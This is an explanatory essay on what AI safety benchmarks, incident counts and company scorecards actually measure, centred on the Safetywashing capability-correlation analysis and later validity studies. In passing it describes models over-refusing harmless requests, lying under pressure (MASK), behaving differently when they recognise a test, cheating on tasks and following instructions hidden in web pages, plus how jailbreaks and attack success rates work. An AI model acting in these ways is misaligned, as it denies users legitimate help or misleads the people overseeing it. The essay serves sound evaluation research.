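# Do AI Safety Indicators Measure Risk, or Only Capability and Deployment?

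## What AI safety indicators record and what risk means

AI safety indicators are numbers that researchers, companies and governments use to judge how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems are and whether the danger is growing. Each stands in for something nobody can observe directly, as a thermometer reading stands in for an infection. The numbers come from test questions, staged attacks on AI models, archives of press reports and panels of experts who grade companies.

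Safety indicators do not always agree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that scores kept improving on HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of tests for harmful behaviour. Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Yet new incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Neither trend shows whether the world has become safer. Incidents could have risen because AI systems do more harm each time someone uses them, because more people use them, or because more journalists are looking for incidents. Scores could have risen because models behave better everywhere, or only because developers have trained them to refuse the sort of request that appears in the tests.

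### What each kind of indicator records

A capability benchmark is a standard test of what a model can do. It has a fixed set of tasks and a way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs for the model to fix. These scores do not measure harm, but they can be relevant to it, because a model cannot help with an attack that is beyond its skill. Capability and safety tests overlap for the same reason. Stanford HAI lists Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, among its "responsible AI" benchmarks, and a higher Cybench score means the model is more useful to both attackers and defenders.

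A safety benchmark tests whether a model avoids harmful or unwanted behaviour. A typical example is HarmBench, one of the five tests in HELM Safety. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes the HELM version, in which one program sends the model 400 requests for help with such things as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and a second program, called a classifier, marks each reply safe or unsafe. SimpleSafetyTests works the same way with 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page. The result of such a test is the proportion of replies to one list of requests that one classifier marked safe.

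Small differences in set-up change what that proportion means. The original HarmBench applied 16 attack methods to its requests and used a different classifier, whereas HELM Safety puts the requests to the model directly, so two scores under the same name can come from quite different tests. An overall HELM Safety score of 0.95 is an average of the HarmBench result and results on social bias, hostile conversations and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. AILuminate, another safety benchmark, covers 12 categories of hazard and gives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". A separate AILuminate evaluation covers users who deliberately try to get round the model's defences.

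In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The usual attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, which rewords a request, adds a phrase to it or encodes it so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge decides produced the unwanted behaviour. The judge may be a person, another model, or a simple program that searches the reply for certain words. The rate therefore depends on the list of harmful requests, the method of disguising them, the model's settings and the judge, as well as the model itself.

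The attack success rate also depends on the counting rule. If a single try works 1% of the time and tries are independent, at least one of 100 tries will work about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). For the same model, a team would therefore publish 1% if it reports single tries and 63% if it lets the attacker keep the best of 100. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate of a probability that is meaningful only once a threat model specifies which attacks are used, what they target, and under what constraints. Precision alone does not help, since, as they point out, one could define unsafe behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error.

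Incident counts cover events outside the laboratory. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident for the AI Incident Database as an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is implicated. Human editors check each submission against that definition. Entry 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, and its totals are much larger than the database's.

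McGregor and colleagues call their definition of an incident "eventy", meaning that somebody has to allege that something happened. When researchers showed that slight changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, the editors did not log an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. They proposed a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. They also proposed treating repeats of a known incident as "variants" of it if they involve the same causes and the same system. The headline count is therefore the number of distinct alleged incidents. It excludes dangers that have not yet hurt anyone and does not measure how many people were harmed.

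Company scorecards are further removed from the AI systems themselves. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's staff gather public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts read this evidence and give grades from A to F, each weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. The averages summarize seven people's opinions of what companies have published or disclosed. The evidence includes benchmark results, so the index is not fully independent of the test scores people quote alongside it.

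### Probability, severity and what they depend on

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four ordinary meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected value, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and each error costs an average of $500,000 in claims, the risk in the expected-value sense is $5,000 per consultation.

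Policy documents mostly define risk as the probability and severity of harm combined. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, as does the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). The term "underlying risk" means the probability and severity of future harm, whether or not any harm has occurred yet.

Keeping probability and severity separate matters when reading a record of past harm. An accident that kills ten people and has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year causes one expected death a year. So does an accident that kills a million people and has a one-in-a-million chance each year. After a decade, the ten-person accident will probably have happened at least once (the chance is about 65%), while the million-person accident will almost certainly not have happened and so won't appear in the record.

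People who study natural disasters break risk down further. UNDRR's *Disaster risk*, an entry in the UN's disaster terminology, treats it as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. A hazard is something that can do damage, such as a flood. PreventionWeb's *GAR 2015* (2015) uses exposure to mean the people and property in places where the hazard can strike, and vulnerability to mean how susceptible they are to damage. Capacity is the ability to cope. A town that builds on its flood plain raises its flood risk even if the weather stays the same.

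The scheme applies to AI with some adjustment. The hazard is a dangerous output or action by an AI system. Exposure is the number of opportunities the system has to do harm, such as conversations held or miles driven. Vulnerability is how easily a bad output turns into an injury or a loss, though security engineers use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For deliberate harm, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula from national security work, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and warns that it is a heuristic, not a literal equation. Attackers adapt to defences, so the factors do not vary independently.

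Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medicines occasionally recommends a dangerous dose. The expected number of injuries in a year is the number of conversations that year, times the rate of dangerous answers per conversation, times the chance that a dangerous answer leads to an injury.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 1 million | 4 million |
| Dangerous answers per million conversations (hazard) | 2 | 1 |
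| Chance that a dangerous answer injures someone (vulnerability) | 5% | 10% |
| Expected injuries | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Between the two years the developer has halved the rate of dangerous answers, and a good safety test would show the improvement. But use has grown fourfold, and many of the new users look after relatives at home with no pharmacist to catch a mistake, so the risk has quadrupled. If injuries occur independently of one another, there is still about a 61% chance that nobody is injured in either year. In that case, an incident archive has no entry and the safety score has gone up, despite the higher risk.

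The table is easy to fill in because its numbers are invented. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) reserves the word "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can reliably estimate an event's likelihood, its severity, or both. It gives cyberattacks as an example. We can know that AI systems help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks will follow across an economy, or how much worse they will be.

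### Terms for judging an indicator

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one of interest. A company's stated commitments are a proxy for its conduct, and the Future of Life Institute itself calls them an unreliable one.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers claim it measures. Citing the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says the question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that has no direct measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives the example of intelligence. A model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The same question applies to safety benchmarks, because safety is at least as loosely defined as intelligence.

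A propensity is how often a model tends to do something, as distinct from whether it can. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Most safety benchmarks sample a propensity under test conditions.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when two tests put a set of models in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders have no consistent relation. When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a capability test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and a safety test ranks the same models 1, 2, 4, 3, then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

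A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time that adds to a stock or drains it. The usual example is a bathtub, where the water is the stock and the tap and drain are flows. If someone turns the tap down, the water level still rises as long as more water comes in than goes out. The number of incidents per year is a flow, while the number of known, unrepaired software flaws is a stock.

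### Where the interpretations part

There are four main views of what these indicators record. The first is that scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect general capability, because a stronger model understands the questions better and does better on nearly everything, whether or not anyone has made it safer. The second is that the tests measure separate behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request or avoiding a biased answer, which do not add up to a single quantity called safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines this question for 56 benchmarks. The third is that incident counts reflect deployment and reporting more than danger. Finally, some researchers accept much of this criticism but argue that imperfect indicators are still informative if one knows their defects and corrects for them. A person can hold several of these views at once, for instance by attributing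 test scores to capability and incident counts to press attention.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's test scores still apply after release. Testers try a fixed list of requests in limited time, while users face neither limit. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour. If these differences make the scores unreliable, even carefully built tests provide poor evidence about deployed systems.

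The answer also depends on whether minor failures predict disasters. Counting small accidents gives warning of large ones when both have the same causes, but we can learn little from a long list of chatbot mistakes about a catastrophe with different causes.

The views also differ on whether AI risk accumulates. If dangerous conditions build up from year to year, as unrepaired flaws or growing dependence on unreliable systems might, then a yearly count of incidents measures the wrong quantity and could fall while the danger grows.

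## The view that safety scores mostly reflect general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored dozens of openly available language models for general capability, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on well-known safety benchmarks. On around half of the benchmarks, they largely did. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety without having done any safety work, which the paper calls safetywashing.

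The paper appeared in July 2024, and its results are for models of that generation. The best models in its main analysis, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, are now far behind current ones. Anyone can apply the method to newer models, though, and researchers still use the original data to choose benchmarks, as in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026).

### From test scores to a capabilities correlation

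The method starts with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks and 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The benchmarks included MMLU (questions from school and university subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not outweigh the others.

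Next they looked for the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. A model's capability score is its value on that component:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. For the chat models, this one number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the table. With 12 unrelated tests and so few models, it would account for about a fifth. Benchmarks in arithmetic, medicine and common sense therefore seem to share a large factor.

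The last step is to compute the Spearman rank correlation, across models, between the capability score and a safety score. Ren and colleagues first flip any safety score that counts failures, so that higher always means safer. They call the result the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, so 80% means a correlation of 0.8.

Four invented models are enough to show the arithmetic.

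| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.95 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.32 | 70 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.32 | 65 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 1.95 | 90 | 75 |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so model A's 20 becomes −1.34. Its reading score of 40 becomes −1.41. With two positively correlated tests, the first principal component gives each a weight of 1/√2, so A's capability score is (−1.34 − 1.41)/√2, or −1.95. On the ethics quiz, the models keep their capability order except that B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the capabilities correlation is 0.8. On jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 10 and the correlation is 0. Model B is the most resistant to jailbreaks, perhaps because its developer worked hardest on this.

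A capability score built from benchmarks might show only that benchmarks resemble one another. To check this, Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison using training compute, the amount of computation used to train each model, in place of the capability score. They could establish this amount for 21 of the 26 chat models. Where no public figure existed, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The capability score is supported by its 96.5% correlation with training compute among 27 base models, which have had no conversational training.

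### Which benchmarks follow capability

The table below gives the results for a selection of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models | Training compute (chat models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Correct moral judgements of everyday scenarios | 82.2% | 70.3% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
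| MT-Bench | Good replies in longer conversations | 78.7% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −31.4% | −79.2% | −15.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | 30.8% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful play in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% | −66.8% |
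| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for judging the high correlations. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low.

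The 67.5% is a slightly generous comparison, because it measures how single tests correlate with each other, while the table correlates single tests with a composite, which is less noisy. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with the composite at 83% on average, ranging from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come very close to that average even though, unlike the 12, they are not part of the composite. By this measure, the two tests rank models by general ability about as well as a typical capability benchmark.

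The 40% cutoff has some statistical basis. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would give a rank correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty. But eight of the models are different sizes of one family, Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even if all 26 were independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 80% would run from about 60% to 91%, and the interval around the −37.3% for ambiguous BBQ would run from about −66% to just above zero. The high correlations are therefore reliable, but many of the low ones could actually be moderate or zero.

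The 40% cutoff is also one-sided. Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI as having a low correlation with capability, although −49.9% is further from zero than 40%. A one-sided cutoff makes sense if the worry is that developers can raise a score by building bigger models, because a negative correlation rules that out. But a negatively correlated score is still not independent of capability. WMDP's correlation of −87.5% is as strong as QuALITY's, in the opposite direction.

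The paper's most instructive contrast is probably between two machine ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the morally right answer, which is a matter of knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI measures how a model behaves when it is trying to win a game, which is a propensity. The models that knew most about morality tended to play less morally. Ren and colleagues warn against treating the distinction between knowledge and propensity as a rule, because they found it hard to predict a benchmark's correlation with general capability from a description of what it tests.

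Robustness tests are just as unpredictable. AdvGLUE takes an older set of language exercises and adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to cause errors. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the unaltered exercises, so the changes did nothing to separate robustness from ability. ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers find hard, correlates at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Robustness to an attack that computes a new disturbance for each image correlates at −41.8%. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's senior author, led the work on ETHICS and ImageNet-A, so the paper did not simply favour its authors' own benchmarks.

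Changing how a benchmark is scored can affect its correlation with capabilities as much as switching to a different benchmark. When models choose from a list of answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the capabilities correlation is 81.2%. It drops to 32.8% when chat models write their own answers and a judge marks only whether they are true. Under that scoring, a weak model can be marked truthful for replying that it has no comment. When answers must also be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%.

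The correlations between safety scores and general capability also change as models improve. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more popular misconceptions, but that the trend reversed in still larger models. An evaluator who computed the correlation early on would have concluded that higher TruthfulQA scores did not reflect greater general capability.

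The "around half" figure depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues include QuALITY and GPQA because researchers have used them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Those experiments use the questions to test whether a weaker judge can reach the right answer with help. Few people would offer a model's own GPQA score as evidence that it is safe. Leaving such tests out would lower the proportion, but ETHICS and TruthfulQA would still correlate strongly with general capability.

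Such scores have been misused. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two versions. In the ambiguous version, a model might read that an old man and a young man were waiting for a taxi and be asked which of them could not use the app. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer, so it tests reading comprehension, and its capabilities correlation is 76.8%. The BBQ paper presented this version as a contrast to the ambiguous one. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nonetheless reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

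The paper suggests three reasons why capability work keeps being presented as safety work. People assume that work from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety research. Companies under public or regulatory pressure want to look responsible. Researchers describe capability work as safety work when the funder cares about safety. None of these explanations requires anyone to lie, and the paper doesn't try to measure them.

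### How a calibration score becomes an accuracy score

Capability affects measures of calibration in a way that can be shown exactly with mathematics. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration matters for safety because it lets a user tell when not to rely on an answer.

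A common way of scoring confidence is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Now sort the N answers into groups by confidence. Group k contains nₖ answers, all given with confidence qₖ, and a fraction pₖ of them are right. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the decomposition:

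Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(qₖ − pₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖpₖ(1 − pₖ)

The first term is the calibration error, the squared gap between confidence and success rate. The second, called refinement, depends only on how often the model is right within each group, and it shrinks towards zero as the model gets closer to always being right.

A model that gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time has a calibration error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and a refinement term of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.10. The overconfident model scores much better, so a reader who treated the Brier score as a measure of calibration would trust the wrong model's confidence.

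Statisticians have long known that the Brier score and similar measures reward accuracy as well as calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the decomposition that isolates the calibration term to Sanders in 1963 and DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983, and *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) repeats the warning that complex models can do well on such scores through accuracy alone. Ren and colleagues measure the size of the effect in practice. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score correlates with accuracy at 95.5%, while the square root of the calibration term alone, the root mean squared calibration error, correlates with accuracy at 20.1%. For image classifiers, the two figures are 98.5% and 15.2%.

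The low figures vary more than the high ones. On two other question sets, the calibration error of chat models correlates with accuracy at 38.6% and 47.9%, and the second figure is above the paper's own threshold. That figure falls to −7.0% after temperature tuning, a standard correction that adjusts each model's confidence by a single factor. So calibration error depends far less on accuracy than the Brier score does, but still depends on it somewhat.

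Ren and colleagues add a qualification that matters beyond calibration. The Brier score may be appropriate for comparing calibration methods on one model, because accuracy stays much the same and any change in the score comes from its calibration term. The problem arises when someone uses it to compare different models.

### What a correlation can prove

A safety score can be valid even when it has a high capabilities correlation. For the chatbot that answers questions about medicines, more knowledge of pharmacology will lead to fewer dangerous dose recommendations, so a test of its dosage advice will correlate strongly with MedQA and with capability in general. The test is still good because a higher score does mean fewer injuries per conversation. The correlation becomes an objection only when someone presents the score as evidence of something other than knowledge, such as honesty or restraint.

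Ren and colleagues accept that some failures, including accidents and invented facts, become rarer as models improve. But they argue that the same improvement makes a model more useful to someone planning an attack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that OpenAI's GPT-5 may rate as less safe than its GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

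A low correlation with capability proves even less, since scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation of zero. Ren and colleagues state that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, and some of their own data illustrate this. On MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, most models scored close to 100%, so their ranking is largely due to chance. The test's 46.7% correlation with capability is therefore little evidence about either morality or capability.

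Noise can also hide a strong relationship. By a standard result in test theory, random error multiplies an observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that is not error. If a benchmark's true correlation with capability is 0.8 and its reliability is only 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.2 ≈ 0.36, which counts as low. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers aim for benchmarks with low capabilities correlations. This gives designers an incentive to build unreliable tests, because that is the easiest way to get a low correlation, so those who follow the advice need to report reliability too.

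Negative correlations need care for a different reason, which is that a model too weak to do anything can't do harm. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate phones at 684 risky moments, such as a payment screen the user had not approved, and recorded whether the next action was safe, unsafe or useless. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest agent, acted unsafely in 9.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, in 10.4%. On that figure alone, the two look about equally safe. But AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases and chose the safe action in only 19.0%, compared with 62.0% for Gemini.

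When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots, leaving several of the agents unable to see the screen, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Across all eight agents, general skill at using a phone correlated at 0.91 with doing anything relevant at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with choosing the safe action when the agent did something relevant. Eight agents are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely, but the pattern is clear enough. When capability affects a safety score, it can make weak models look good as well as strong ones.

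Something similar may explain the jailbreak results in the table. Among base models, resistance to human-written jailbreaks has a −79.2% correlation with capability, probably because the weakest models fail to produce a coherent harmful answer, which counts as resistance. Among chat models, the correlation is only −31.4%. Chat models have had refusal training of varying thoroughness, which seems to matter more than their size.

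The most serious limit of a correlation across models is that it compares different models at one moment, while most people who quote a safety score want to know whether some intervention made a model safer. If the developers of the four invented models each applied a new training method that raised the ethics score by 10 points and left the maths and reading scores unchanged, the models would stay in the same order and the capabilities correlation would still be 0.8, even though the entire improvement came from the new method.

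MASK, which shares its lead author with *Safetywashing*, measures honesty separately from accuracy. A model answers a factual question asked neutrally, then answers it again under some pressure to lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, it counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Incapacity may partly explain the negative correlation, because smaller models more often have no settled belief, and a model without one cannot count as lying.

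Neither figure predicts how a given model will respond to attempts to make it more honest. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2% and that of the larger Llama 2 13B by 8.8%. A method that adjusts the models' internal representations raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

A change to a single model can also make it less safe without reducing the quality of its text. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six small models before and after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In nine of the 45 compressed versions, text quality held steady or improved while the rate at which the model refused harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.5 points on a standard measure of text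 quality, while its refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points.

Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. Pooling the models would have produced a single correlation that was wrong for many of them, a problem known as Simpson's paradox. The largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to frontier systems, but pooling can mislead in this way at any model size.

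Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across models would do no harm if researchers agreed to hold the model constant whenever they tested a safety method. They doubt the agreement would last, because early researchers on image corruption proposed metrics that corrected for general accuracy, and later work drifted back to uncorrected ones. This is a fair reason to prefer benchmarks that are hard to abuse. But the concern is about how people will use a score, and a careful before-and-after comparison of one model is still good evidence about that model, even on a benchmark that correlates highly with general capability.

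### Progress that would have come anyway

*Safetywashing* makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a given safety score measures capability. The second, which matters most to the authors, is that progress on that score would have come anyway, without any safety work. They want researchers to aim for differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that benefit a system's safety more than its other properties. They argue that if larger models will be better calibrated or better informed in any case, safety researchers should work instead on problems that scale will not solve.

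A correlation between safety scores and compute does not establish the second claim, that the progress would have come anyway, because developers who can afford the most computation can also afford the most safety staff. If the biggest models had the best safety training, safety scores would rise with compute even if compute contributed nothing, and the progress would not have come without that training.

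Base models allow a partial check on whether unequal safety budgets explain the correlation, because they have not been through the later training in which developers teach a model to refuse or to be polite. Among base models, ETHICS still correlates with capability at 70.3% and TruthfulQA at 69.7%, so unequal safety budgets cannot explain most of the pattern on these two tests. They may explain some of it, since TruthfulQA scores rise more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models. Unequal budgets are harder to dismiss as an explanation for other kinds of test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of newer models, found that correlations between capability and two safety outcomes averaged close to zero among models from the same developer.

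A safety score's correlation with capability does not settle whether the score can provide evidence of safety work. WMDP safety scores track capability almost perfectly, but in reverse, so more capable models score worse. Models are not expected to lose their knowledge of dangerous biology as they grow. If a developer's WMDP safety score improves while the model's general ability holds up, somebody has deliberately removed or suppressed that knowledge. The improvement is therefore good evidence of safety work, even though the score mostly reflects capability.

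By contrast, the direct-request version of HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse openly harmful requests and is the closest to the version in HELM Safety, has a capabilities correlation of only −18.2% among chat models. General capability therefore does little to explain the high HarmBench scores of recent models. They probably score well because nearly every large developer now trains its models to refuse such requests. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent creates commercial and legal problems for its developer, whatever the developer thinks about long-term risk. This progress too might have come anyway, for commercial and legal reasons that a capabilities correlation does not measure.

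## The view that safety scores measure separate behaviours, not overall risk

A safety score that is not correlated with general capability can still be a poor guide to a model's overall safety. A model that reliably refuses openly harmful requests may still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or cheat on a task it cannot finish. On this view, many safety tests measure real behaviours that capability does not explain, but their results do not combine into a single measure of overall safety.

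General capability behaves much like a single quantity. If safety does too, safety tests can stand in for one another, and a company choosing a model can use whichever one is available.

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, describes construct-validity problems in the benchmarks' definitions, tasks and scoring. But a review of test designs cannot show whether two tests rank models in the same order, because that requires running the same models on both.

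### Whether tests with the same label agree

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check a new test against others. A new anxiety questionnaire should rank people in much the same order as existing anxiety questionnaires (convergent validity) and agree less closely with tests of other things, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). They also wanted to know whether the method of testing produced the agreement, since people who tick "agree" to everything will get similar scores on any two questionnaires.

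Few AI benchmarks have passed such checks, so there is no trusted test to compare a new one with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks. They assigned each of 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, based mainly on how its makers described it. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks, then dropped eight whose rankings they could not trust. One was bAbI, a set of simple puzzles. Its instructions required one-word answers, but 52 of the correct answers had two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

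Desai and colleagues computed the rank correlation across models for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. If the labels are meaningful, the same-label average should be high and the different-label average lower.

Capability benchmarks pass the first check. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Among tests of refusal, bias and the ability to spot harmful text, many pairs had correlations that were near zero or negative, so two tests labelled as measuring bias may rank models in unrelated orders. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so old, weak models did not cause it.

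Capability benchmarks fail the second check. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests, as one would expect if both depended on a single general ability. Four of the safety groups (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) also correlated more strongly, ignoring sign, with capability than with other kinds of safety test. This gives some support to the argument in *Safetywashing*, but the correlations differed by only 0.04 on average.

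A correlation between total scores can hide a lot, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its simplest form gives the probability that model m answers question i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the model's level on some hidden trait and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. A model whose level is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted the formula twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then predicted the fifth of the answers that they had held back.

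The measure of prediction was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Among benchmarks with the same label, using separate traits improved this by an average of 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety. The safety gain is nearly three times as large, but still small, so safety benchmarks with the same label do have something in common, though less than capability benchmarks do.

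The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" With both scored so that higher is better, their correlation was −0.42. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Averaging the two scores would hide this, because a model that refuses everything (100% on refusal, 0% on over-refusal) and a model that answers everything (the reverse) would both average 50%.

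Refusal and over-refusal may partly reflect a single trait, caution, which raises a model's score on one test and lowers it on the other, so a negative correlation does not have to mean that the two traits are unrelated. The correlation was weaker among models released since October 2024 (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51). Developers may be getting better at teaching models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

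### How the form of a test affects its ranking

Campbell and Fiske's worry about method applies to bias benchmarks. If "gender bias" is one thing, different tests of gender bias should agree more closely than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups of people on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

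They also asked whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicts agreement between two benchmarks. They sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, short answers checked against a key, and free answers marked by a judge model. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by judge models and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

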